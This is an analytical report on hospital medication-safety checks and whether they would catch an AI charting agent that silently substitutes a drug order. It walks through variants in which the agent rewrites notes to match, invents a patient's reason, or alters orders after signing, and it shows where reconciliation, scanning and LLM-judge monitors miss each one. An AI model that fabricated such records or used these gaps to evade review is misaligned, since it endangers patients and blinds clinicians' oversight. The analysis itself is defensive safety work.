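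The home list has no entry to compare with a newly started treatment. Suppose a clinician chooses hydroxyzine for itching that began in hospital, but the agent orders hydralazine. Neither drug is on the home list, so hydralazine looks like any other treatment started during the stay if the reviewer reads only that list and the drug chart. Checking why it was ordered would help if the note still said hydroxyzine. The home list also has no anticoagulant entry to compare with when a patient who has never taken one develops atrial fibrillation in hospital.

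### The apixaban patient goes home

Suppose nobody noticed the swap at admission and the patient with the skin infection is now ready to leave. The home list shows apixaban, but the drug chart and draft discharge orders show rivaroxaban. What happens next depends largely on the notes.

| Notes about the anticoagulant | What a careful reviewer would probably do | Likely drug at home |
|---|---|---|
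| "Continue apixaban" | See that the order contradicts the plan and ask the clinician | Apixaban |
| No mention | Ask the clinician, or assume a permitted interchange | Apixaban if the reviewer asks |
| "Continue rivaroxaban" | Notice that the patient was not taking rivaroxaban before, and ask | Apixaban |
| "Changed to rivaroxaban; patient prefers one tablet a day" | Class the change as intended and documented | Rivaroxaban |

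When the notes give no reason for the swap, reconciliation has a good chance of catching it, provided someone checks the home medication list. At the London hospital, pharmacists wrote discharge orders by reordering the inpatient medicines the patient still needed, and they also checked the medication history. Without the history check, reordering would send the patient home on rivaroxaban. A reviewer who assumed the swap was a permitted interchange might switch the patient back to apixaban at discharge, which would correct the treatment without anyone learning that the agent had changed it.

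When the invented reason is documented, the same reviewer can follow the procedure correctly and approve the swap. The reason is plausible, and documenting intended changes is one of the steps that Schnipper and colleagues list, so the reviewer has no more cause to call the clinician than for any other documented change.

The patient could still expose a false reason for changing the drug. If a pharmacist reviewing the new list says "you asked for a once-daily tablet", the patient can say they didn't. They don't need to understand anticoagulants to do this, which matters because only 37% of the patients assessed during the MARQUIS2 programme had a high understanding of their medicines. But the pharmacist has to mention the reason as well as the new drug, and the patient has to be well enough to object.

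If neither happens, the swap continues after discharge. The discharge letter lists rivaroxaban as a current medication, the family doctor prescribes it, and the community pharmacy dispenses it. At the next admission, even staff who carefully build the home list from the patient, the pill bottles and the pharmacy will get rivaroxaban from all three sources.

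## Barcode scanning at the bedside

Staff reconcile a patient's medicines only a few times during a hospital stay, but nurses give medicines several times a day. In hospitals that use barcode medication administration, nurses scan each dose before giving it.

### From wristband to administration record

*An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) describes the procedure on a surgical ward in London. The nurse opens the patient's medication record on a wheeled computer, which displays a prompt to scan the patient's wristband. The full list of medicines then appears. The nurse scans the barcode on each package, and the software compares the product with the patient's orders. If everything matches, the nurse gives the medicines and signs once for all of them.

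If the wristband or a drug does not match, a warning appears, and the nurse can correct the mistake or enter a reason for going ahead. In the US systems studied in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), nurses also scanned their own ID badges, and a central database stored every warning, override and dose.

Barcode scanning is meant to confirm five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The wristband identifies the patient. The software takes the other four from the active order, so for those "right" means "as ordered".

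The administration record lists a dose as given once the nurse signs for it, whether or not the patient has swallowed it. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses sometimes signed for medicines before patients had taken them. At one of the Dutch hospitals described in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the nurses' routine for patients who were asleep or away was to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at 2 a.m.

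The record names the drug, so a clinician who read it could notice that the patient was getting rivaroxaban. But Koppel and colleagues found that physicians did not routinely read such records. Some had no training or login for the system, and the display did not always suit them. The data are from 2003 to 2006, and access has probably improved since.

### How many errors scanning prevents

Poon and colleagues observed 14,041 doses at a US academic medical centre that was introducing scanning together with an electronic administration record. Excluding doses given too early or too late, they found errors in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it, a relative reduction of 41.4%, or roughly one fewer error for every 21 doses. Errors that two clinicians judged potentially harmful fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27.3%, but potentially harmful timing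 errors did not change significantly.

The team also reviewed 3,082 order transcriptions and found errors in 6.1% of those made without the system and in none of those made with it. An agent reintroduces a copying step, but it happens before the order exists, so a scanner can't detect a mistake in it.

The study compared units before and after the change, without randomising them. It also tested the scanner and the electronic record together, so it can't show how much the scanner contributed by itself.

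Later studies mostly agree that scanning helps, but they disagree on how much. A review of controlled trials, *Impact of interventions designed to reduce medication administration errors in hospitals* (2014), found 29% fewer errors when scanning was used with an electronic record (risk ratio 0.71, 95% interval 5% to 47% fewer). Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, summarise four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, route or patient but does little about errors in timing. The results vary considerably between studies.

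Most of that evidence comes from the United States, where hospitals usually supply drugs as single barcoded doses. Tan and colleagues looked for studies from hospitals that don't do this and found only four. Three gave weak or moderate evidence that scanning reduces some types of error, and one gave weak evidence that it makes wrong-time errors more common.

Mahmoud and colleagues are studying three groups of hospitals in England, where scanner use varies widely between wards. They planned to watch about 1,200 doses in each group and compare every warning with what the observer saw, to separate real errors from false alarms. *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* (Mahmoud, 2025) reports that the team had developed 13 hypotheses about when scanning works and was still testing them in late 2025.

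### Doses that nurses do not scan properly

Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that scanning works only if nurses do it before giving the dose and for one patient at a time. Nurses often don't scan this way. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew the students were observing them but not exactly what the students were recording.

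Nurses used at least one workaround, an informal departure from the scanning procedure, in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). The most common type (36%) was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Another 28% involved the patient scan, for example because the patient had no wristband, and 11% involved the drug scan, such as scanning several patients' medicines together or ignoring an alert.

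Workload seems to matter a great deal. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. They were 3.6 times as high on the late-evening round as on the early-morning one.

*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) uses the same observations. The odds of an administration error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. This does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors, because a rushed nurse may both skip scans and make mistakes. Of the errors, 78% were missed doses and 8% were drugs that nobody had ordered for the patient.

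Koppel and colleagues studied why staff at five US hospitals worked around barcode scanning, and identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs and carts, or wore them on belt rings, so that they could scan without going to the patient. The probable causes included dead scanner batteries, dropped wireless connections, wristbands that patients had chewed, and drug barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

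In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses recorded 10.3% of doses without a confirming scan. In about three-quarters of those cases, the only reason they gave was a scanning failure. Nurses may therefore have made many of these overrides to get a drug to a patient when the equipment did not work, rather than to ignore a warning.

The problem persists in more recent studies. Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in Norway for *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, and found departures from policy in more than half of their observations, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021). Feedback to nurses can help. In a project on five wards, described in *Raising the barcode* (Grailey, Brazier and Franklin, 2024), scanning increased for six weeks and then levelled off for the remaining twelve.

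Nurses on the London ward did much better, scanning 95% of the doses that had a usable barcode, although Barakat and Franklin began observing only four days after the ward introduced the system. Of the 12 usable barcodes the nurses missed, 11 were on enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant that they prepared in the medicines room, usually leaving the box behind. Infection-control rules kept the computer out of side rooms, so three nurses scanned a sticker from the patient's notes instead of the wristband, though all three checked the wristband by eye.

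Scanning did not lengthen the drug round, which took 68 minutes on average on both this ward and a similar ward without scanners.

### The Vanderbilt case

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville involved the kind of mistake that scanning is meant to prevent. On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old patient with a brain injury asked for something to relieve claustrophobia before a PET scan. A physician ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The federal inspection report, reproduced in *Incident report 203*, shows that the pharmacy verified the order at 2:49 p.m. Ten minutes later, a nurse took vecuronium from a dispensing cabinet. This drug paralyses the muscles, and nobody had ordered it for the patient.

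The nurse had not found Versed on the patient's profile in the cabinet. According to ISMP, a medication-safety organisation, the nurse switched on the override, typed "VE" and selected vecuronium by mistake. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* adds that the cabinet showed only generic names, so the search brought up vecuronium instead of Versed. Nobody completed a barcode scan before the patient received the drug. The patient died the next day (AORN, 2022), and prosecutors later charged the nurse with reckless homicide.

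At Vanderbilt, the active order was for midazolam, the correct drug, so scanning the vecuronium should have triggered a warning. Scanning would not catch a silent substitution, in which the order itself is wrong and the drug matches it. If an agent had ordered vecuronium in place of midazolam, the scan would have shown a match, though a pharmacist would have had good reason to question a paralysing drug ordered for anxiety.

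### When the order is wrong

The scanner's response depends only on whether the drug in the nurse's hand matches the order.

| Active order | Drug the nurse scans | Result | Does the patient get the apixaban the clinician chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | Apixaban | Confirmation | Yes |
| Apixaban | Rivaroxaban | Warning | Yes, if the nurse corrects the mistake |
| Rivaroxaban, written by the agent | Rivaroxaban | Confirmation | No |
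| Rivaroxaban, written by the agent | Apixaban | Warning | Only if the nurse overrides the warning or gets the order corrected |

A nurse would scan apixaban against a rivaroxaban order only after taking out apixaban from memory or habit. The warning would then be a clue that something was wrong with the order, but the nurse would probably assume that they had taken out the wrong drug, put it back and give rivaroxaban. Of the 14 warnings Barakat and Franklin observed, only one involved a real error, in which the nurse had picked tablets when the order was for an injection. The others had causes such as an unrecognised barcode or a dose of half a tablet.

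The hospital's statistics would then count the warning as a success. Koppel and colleagues report 23,828 warnings in a year at four hospitals after which staff apparently changed the drug or the patient, and count these among the benefits of scanning. That is reasonable when the warning caught a human slip. But the data would look the same if a nurse gave up the clinician's chosen drug because of an agent's order.

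Research on administration errors also misses mistakes in the order itself. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025) count a departure from the order as an error. By that definition, a nurse makes an error by overriding the warning and giving apixaban, but not by giving the rivaroxaban the agent ordered.

Skipping the scan has little effect on whether a silent substitution is caught. With or without it, the nurse reads "rivaroxaban" in the medication record and takes rivaroxaban from the cabinet, so the drug matches the record. Better scanning would prevent many human errors, but raising a hospital's scanning rate from 40% to 100% would make it no more likely to discover this swap.

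How the hospital stores its drugs could matter more. British hospitals often use medicines that patients bring from home, and on the London wards nurses usually kept these in bedside lockers. A nurse who opened the locker for rivaroxaban would find a box of apixaban with the patient's name on it. The nurse might then call the clinician, but might also assume that the hospital had changed the drug on purpose. In a US hospital where the rivaroxaban comes from a cabinet, the nurse may never see the patient's own box.

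If the agent ordered hydralazine for the patient with itching, the scanner would confirm that drug too. But a nurse may check the patient's blood pressure before giving a drug that lowers it. If the pressure is normal and the patient has never had high blood pressure, the nurse has a reason to question the order. Koppel and colleagues list skipping such checks among the workarounds, so hospitals cannot rely on nurses to catch the error this way.

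### Whether a confirming scan discourages questions

Nurses sometimes let the scanner replace their own checks. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses scanned drugs without reading the name and dose, relying only on the alarm to detect errors. They list a "false sense of security" among the causes of workarounds, but did not measure how often it occurred.

In Barakat and Franklin's study, more patients had their identity checked on the ward with barcode scanners, but nurses did fewer of the checks by eye. On the ward without scanners, nurses checked the wristband by eye for 35 of 47 patients (74%). On the ward with scanners, they identified all 43 patients by some method but checked only 16 wristbands by eye (37%). The sample is small, and the two wards may have differed in other ways. Some nurses also seemed to believe that they no longer needed to check details such as expiry dates.

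In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a 2026 focus group study, pharmacists at a children's hospital said one benefit of scanning was that it could replace a colleague's manual double-check. Nurses interviewed in Saudi Arabia for *It’s Not Just a System Error* (2026) also valued scanning but said that technology should support clinical judgement, not replace it.

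None of these studies tested whether a confirming scan makes a nurse less likely to ask if the patient should be taking the drug. The effect on silent substitution may be small, because a nurse without a scanner would compare the tablet with the same order and also find a match. Relying on the scanner does harm only if the nurse would otherwise have questioned the order, for example after remembering the ward round or listening to the patient.

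A patient who has taken apixaban twice a day for years might also notice that the tablet looks different, or ask why there is only one a day. But a nurse who has just seen the scanner confirm the drug could easily reply that the doctor ordered it.

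## What changes when an agent writes both the order and the notes

A pharmacist or nurse who doubts the rivaroxaban order can open the notes to see what the clinician planned. If the agent also drafted the notes, they show only what the agent recorded as the plan. Each of the other checks also relies on a reference that the agent could have written.

| Check | Reference | How an agent could come to write it | Evidence from outside the agent |
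|---|---|---|---|
| Indication rule | Problem list | Adds a diagnosis while charting, or picks one to clear an alert | Diagnoses that clinicians recorded earlier |
| Pharmacist verification | Progress note | Drafts the note, or summarises the chart | The clinician's reply to a question |
| Medication reconciliation | Home medication list and the recorded reason for a change | Compiles the list, or supplies the reason | The patient, the pill boxes and the community pharmacy |
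| Barcode scan | Active order | Drafts the order, or changes it later | None that the scanner reads |

An agent does not need unusual permissions to do this. Hyperscribe, an agent that turns visit audio into chart updates, already fills in several of these fields. One clinician quoted in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* praised how well it captured medications, allergies and past medical history. These make up much of the information prescribing software uses to check a new order.

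AI tools can also compile the home medication list. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a tool that records medication histories from speech and video in simulated interviews. The tool recorded 98% of 2,160 data points correctly. Of its 46 errors, 36 were wrong entries rather than missing ones, including wrong drug names, strengths, directions and indications. Some may have come from confusing nearly identical products, such as 145 mg and 160 mg tablets. The tool did well at a tedious job in which people make mistakes too, but errors in the home list are especially damaging because reconciliation relies on it.

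### From speech to order

An agent that turns a spoken decision into an order does the job of the clerk in a paper system. In Hyperscribe, software converts the audio to text and labels the speakers, a language model picks out the instructions, and further model calls turn each instruction into a command for the chart. The process takes a median of 8.1 seconds per stretch of audio, mostly spent finding the instructions.

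In the developers' experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note produced at least one error, usually because the model's output had the wrong format or the wrong type of value. Automatic retries fixed 94.2% of these errors. These retries respond to malformed output, so they would not catch a correctly formatted order for rivaroxaban 20 mg once daily, even if that dose were wrong for the patient.

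Because the order and the note come from the same early steps, the same mistake can appear in both. If the agent makes a mistake only while filling in the order, the right drug will still be in the note. But if the clinician says "hydroxyzine" and the speech software transcribes it as "hydralazine", the order and the note's plan will probably both list hydralazine. The record would then be as consistent as if the agent had hidden the mistake on purpose.

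Later stages may then invent details to fit the earlier error. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which medical agents that rarely made things up when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% once linked in a chain. Early errors led later agents to fabricate details. For hydralazine, the obvious detail to invent is high blood pressure, which would keep the indication rule from raising an alert.

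Human transcription was also unreliable, as Poon and colleagues found, but people could catch a clerk's mistake by comparing the copy with the doctor's written order. A spoken decision leaves no original unless the hospital keeps the recording. A transcript is a weaker substitute because software wrote it. Hyperscribe's developers gave the transcript its own tab so that clinicians can check it during the visit, which should help them catch misheard names if they look.

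The closed loop starts only at the order, so a hospital could match every order, product and dose electronically without knowing how often its agent had turned a spoken decision into the wrong order.

### The clinician's signature

A clinician who reads the draft before signing checks it against their own memory of the decision, and no agent can edit that memory. This check depends on how closely clinicians read, and the evidence on that is not encouraging.

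Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They caught false statements and missing information at about the same rate. Clinicians may be better at catching errors about a drug they chose an hour ago than errors in someone else's message, but no study cited here has tested that.

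Correcting a draft also takes time, which gives a busy clinician a reason to skim. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies that used 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

#### Errors in AI-written notes

Clinicians have many errors to catch in AI-written notes. In a companion audit, Fox and colleagues' team examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from 142 consultations. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied. The largest group of failures involved allergies and medications that were missing or recorded wrongly. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

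Most studies find that AI scribes leave things out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six tools it compared. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that the errors they found need evaluation to reduce safety risks.

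Some studies rely on physicians to report errors in their own drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians rated drafts from their own clinics for wrong inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. This method misses any errors the physicians overlook. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. False alarms by the software may explain part of that gap, but clinicians probably missed some errors too.

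#### Deferring to wrong advice

Even a clinician who reads the whole draft may defer to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians with AI training could choose whether to use a language model's advice. According to Zheng, Chua and colleagues in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, plausible but wrong suggestions lowered the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 points.

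*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment with 27 radiologists in which the effect was larger. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

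*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found less deference. It put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, counting only errors that people would probably not have made without the software. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them worse.

These experiments probably overstate the danger when a clinician signs off their own decision. The radiologists had to work out the right answer, while the clinician only has to remember having chosen apixaban. The experiments are more relevant when a colleague who missed the ward round signs the draft, or when a pharmacist reads it.

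An invented reason could make deference more likely. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with cited sources and could change their own. Seeing the AI answer raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

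Those numbers are small. The physicians also rated the citations themselves, so someone already leaning towards the AI's answer may have rated them generously. Still, the note "patient prefers one tablet a day" could make the rivaroxaban order more convincing, as a supporting citation did for the wrong answers. A covering doctor would also have less basis for questioning the order than physicians who had just worked out the correct answer themselves.

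### A summary for the pharmacist

Hospitals have begun to use agents to summarise patients' charts for the people who check orders. At Advocate Health, a US health system, an agent reviews a patient's medical history, medications, clinical activity and progress notes and writes a short summary for the pharmacist verifying an order. The health system built the agent with Epic's Agent Factory, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

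Epic and the hospitals say such agents cut administrative work while staying inside the EHR. The best figures come from ECU Health in North Carolina, where an agent summarises charts for nurses who arrange patient transfers. ECU Health says the agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) since it went live. A second ECU agent prepares summaries for discharge planning, so case managers can spend their meetings on whatever is keeping a patient in hospital. Users found the first versions too long, so ECU Health shortened them.

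The case for a pharmacy summary is strong when clinicians write the notes. Pharmacists rarely have time to search the chart for the plan. A summary that put "continue apixaban" beside an order for rivaroxaban would show them the conflict at a glance, and it could catch more silent substitutions than the present system does.

If an agent wrote the note, the same summary could make the swap more convincing. The pharmacist would see an order for rivaroxaban, a note giving a reason for it, and a summary repeating that reason. All three would come from one agent's account of what the clinician said, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence. ECU Health's count of hallucinations would not reveal the problem, because accurately summarizing a false note is not a hallucination.

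A summarising model might not question the note, even if it can reason about medicine. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models difficult published cases along with a clinician's reasoning, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician had missed the right diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps, the models repeated, on average, 58.4% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death.

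GPT-4o repeated most of the harmful steps, while Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations barely changed when it was shown the clinician's reasoning. Telling a model that the clinician was uncertain also reduced how often it copied those steps. An agent's note would rarely include such a warning, because the note presents the plan as settled. The models in the study had to give advice, whereas a summariser has to repeat what the notes contain, so its task gives it even less reason to object.

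Epic sells the record system, a charting tool that drafts notes and orders, and the software for building summary agents, so a hospital could easily get all three from one supplier. HLTH's account does not suggest that one system writes Advocate's orders, notes and summaries. If a hospital's tools also ran on the same model, they might make the same mistakes. A model that misread an abbreviation when writing the note could misread it again when summarising the chart. Using a different model for the summary would reduce that risk, but the second model would still be reading the first one's note and could repeat its errors.

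### AI reviewers and missing information

A hospital could also have a second AI, known as an LLM judge, check the agent's notes against a transcript of the conversation. Fox and colleagues tested such judges on notes from acted and invented consultations. They corrected each note to match its transcript, then made copies with one error each. They evaluated 293 copies with a fact removed, such as an allergy, and 202 with a fact added or changed.

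The team tested eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether they looked for missing facts as well as unsupported ones, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. The team measured how often each version rated the flawed copy below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 79% and 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

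A ward has no correct copy of a note to compare it with. When the judges saw one note at a time, none of the eight versions could separate notes with omissions from complete ones without too many false alarms. One version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues think the judge is much worse at detecting omissions than additions because a missing fact leaves no text to examine. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and letting software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method found 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A Gemini model did somewhat better than the GPT model used in the main tests, but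 it was also much worse at omissions than at additions.

Hospital notes may give different results. The team ran a listing method on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong.

For the apixaban patient, the outcome would depend on how the agent wrote the note. If the clinician said "apixaban" and the agent wrote "continue rivaroxaban", it altered a fact, an error that judges are good at catching. An AI reviewer with an accurate transcript could therefore be one of the better checks on that version of the swap. Without the transcript, it could judge only whether the note made medical sense. In a test of that kind, Fox and colleagues' best judge caught 51.3% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, but those errors were medically wrong statements, and prescribing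 rivaroxaban for atrial fibrillation is not medically wrong.

If the agent left the anticoagulant plan out of the note, that would be the kind of error the judge handles worst, and a pharmacist would find nothing that contradicted the order. Even listing the facts might not help if the drug's name still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the plan could omit "continue apixaban" while the history still listed it as a drug the patient takes at home. Fox and colleagues tested 33 notes in which a removed fact still appeared elsewhere, and their fact-checking system flagged none of them.

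### Whose name the order carries

When a clinician signs an order, it carries the clinician's name, even if an agent chose the drug. Section 482.23 of the federal hospital regulations requires a practitioner to sign drug orders, with an exception for some vaccines. The practitioner must be responsible for the patient's care and have authority under state law and hospital policy to write orders. An agent has no licence, so in a hospital it can prepare an order but cannot sign one. State law can change, and Utah already lets an agent renew some prescriptions outside hospitals.

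The regulations allow the signature to be a weak check. Section 482.24 lets either the practitioner who gave an order or another practitioner responsible for the patient authenticate it. A covering doctor who never heard the decision about apixaban could therefore sign the rivaroxaban draft without breaking the rule. Hospitals may also use standing orders, which let staff start a treatment under an approved protocol and get the signature afterwards. If agents ever act before a clinician signs, they seem likely to do so under standing orders.

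The regulations also require hospitals to use verbal orders infrequently. An ambient tool drafts every order from speech, but the clinician sees the written draft before it takes effect. This is safer than signing a verbal order after the patient has had the drug.

After a mistake, an investigator would check the audit log, the EHR's record of who did what and when. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to give each user a unique identifier and to record activity in systems that hold patient data. It does not specify how to log an action that an agent takes through a clinician's login. In that case, the log may show that the clinician chose rivaroxaban. If the agent has its own account, the log can show that the agent drafted the order and the clinician signed it.

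Whether the agent has its own account or shares the clinician's login matters most if the agent alters an order after the clinician signs it. A separate account would record the change as the agent's, with a timestamp, while a shared login would make it look as if the clinician had revised the order.

Zheng and colleagues propose that software should classify and log every departure from a clinical rule, so that a justified exception and a hidden failure "can never look alike after the fact". They would accept an exception to a flexible rule if a clinician wrote it and it had a recorded reason and a responsible signer. They have not built the system. The rivaroxaban order shows how hard it would be to distinguish the two. The order breaks no rule, and it would have a reason and a signer even if the agent had invented the patient's preference and the clinician had signed without noticing,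 so the log would also have to show who wrote the reason.

The clinician would probably carry the legal risk. Under US malpractice law, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe it, physicians are responsible both when they follow harmful AI advice and when they ignore helpful advice. That may encourage them to read drafts carefully. But if a clinician signed the rivaroxaban draft and later insisted they had said "apixaban", the order, the note and perhaps the log would all list rivaroxaban, and the clinician might need the recording to prove what they said.

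## What the checks catch separately and together

A swapped order reaches the patient only if every check misses it. Several weak checks can therefore form a strong system, as long as they don't all miss the same orders.

The table below rates each check's ability to catch the apixaban patient's swap, assuming that staff built the home medication list from the patient and the community pharmacy. M marks verdicts based on measurements of similar errors, such as mistakes in AI-drafted messages or differences between medication lists, and R marks those based on reasoning alone. No study cited here has tested any of the checks on a silent substitution.

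| Variant | Prescribing software | Clinician's signature | Pharmacist verification | Medication reconciliation | Barcode scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order changes | Unlikely (R): valid drug and dose | Possible (M): knows the choice, may skim | Unlikely (R): little time to open the note | Likely (M): home list shows apixaban | Unlikely (R): drug matches order |
| Order and notes change to agree | Unlikely (R): valid drug and dose | Possible (M): knows the choice, may skim | Unlikely (R): note supports the order | Likely (M): home list shows apixaban | Unlikely (R): drug matches order |
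| Invented reason | Unlikely (R): valid drug and dose | Possible (M): never gave that reason | Unlikely (R): reason explains the change | Unlikely (R): looks like an intended change | Unlikely (R): drug matches order |
| Altered after signing | Unlikely (R): valid drug and dose | Unlikely (R): signed the right order | Unlikely (R): new order is also valid | Possible (R): may wait until discharge | Unlikely (R): drug matches altered order |
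| Reported but never taken | Unlikely (R): no order to check | Possible (R): may notice that no draft appeared | Unlikely (R): nothing in the queue | Likely (M): staff often find omissions | Unlikely (R): no dose to scan |

When hydralazine is ordered in place of hydroxyzine, the ratings for prescribing software and pharmacist verification rise to "possible" if the patient does not have high blood pressure. The rating for reconciliation drops to "unlikely" because the treatment is new.

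Only the signature and reconciliation, which both draw on information from outside the hospital record, ever rate better than "unlikely" for the apixaban patient.

### Multiplying the misses

Checks are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely. The chance that all of them miss an error is then the product of their separate chances of missing it. For three checks that catch shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of errors:

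combined detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose three independent checks catch 50%, 60% and 70% of medication errors. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of errors get past all three, so together the checks catch 94%.

Safety organisations use the same arithmetic. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* calculates that a second check that finds 95% of errors would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) repeats a Canadian calculation in which a 5% error rate falls to 1 in 400 (5% of 5%).

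The three checks catch far fewer substitutions if they all compare the order with the same note and the agent has usually changed that note too. Suppose only a fifth of substitutions leave the note accurate, and all three checks miss the rest. Together, the checks then catch 94% of that fifth, or about 19% of all substitutions. Adding more checks that use the same note could not raise the total above 20%.

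Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. In this example, the three checks catch 10%, 12% and 14% of all substitutions. A hospital that measured those rates correctly and multiplied the corresponding miss rates would expect the three checks together to catch 32% of substitutions, well above the true 19%.

A check with its own source of information helps far more. If the clinician reads each draft and catches half of the swaps, regardless of the note's contents, the checks together catch 59% of them instead of 19%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of real swaps would leave the note accurate.

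### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals have long relied on double-checking, in which two nurses verify a drug before one of them gives it. The nurses compare the drug with the order, so even a perfect double check would pass the rivaroxaban. Studies of double-checking still show whether two human checks catch as many errors as the formula predicts.

In an independent double check, two nurses each check a medicine without knowing what the other found. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a randomised simulation that Westbrook and her colleagues ran to test this method, with full results published in March 2026. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give sets of medicines containing planted errors. They used single checks for some sets and independent double checks for others.

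The last column below shows the share of errors that two fully independent checks would find if each found errors at the single-check rate. For all nurses, that is 1 − (1 − 0.663)², or about 89%.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

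Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half of the expected gain. Experienced nurses came close to the full gain, while early-career nurses showed none, and their drop from 73.0% to 67.0% could be chance. Double-checking added about five minutes per set of medicines.

#### Less effort in pairs

The researchers looked for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task shared with someone else. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook reports that, across all nurses, individuals were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs.

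A loss of that size cannot explain the whole shortfall. If both nurses' detection rates fell by a tenth, from 66.3% to about 60%, two independent checks would still find 84% of the errors, compared with the 77.7% that the pairs found.

#### Errors that are hard for everyone

Some errors are harder to find than others, and this alone would lower the total even if both nurses tried their best and never spoke. Suppose each nurse found 95% of the planted errors in an easy half and 37.6% in a hard half. Each would still find 66.3% overall, but together they would find only 80%, because they would tend to miss the same hard errors. The split is invented, but it shows that a moderate difference in difficulty could account for most of the gap.

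ISMP makes a related distinction between errors that start in one person's thinking and errors that start in the surroundings. If a nurse miscalculates a dose through a random slip, a colleague is unlikely to repeat it. A confusing label can mislead both of them, even if they check separately. An agent's wrong order is more like the confusing label, because the pharmacist and the nurse both read it.

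### Comparing and judging

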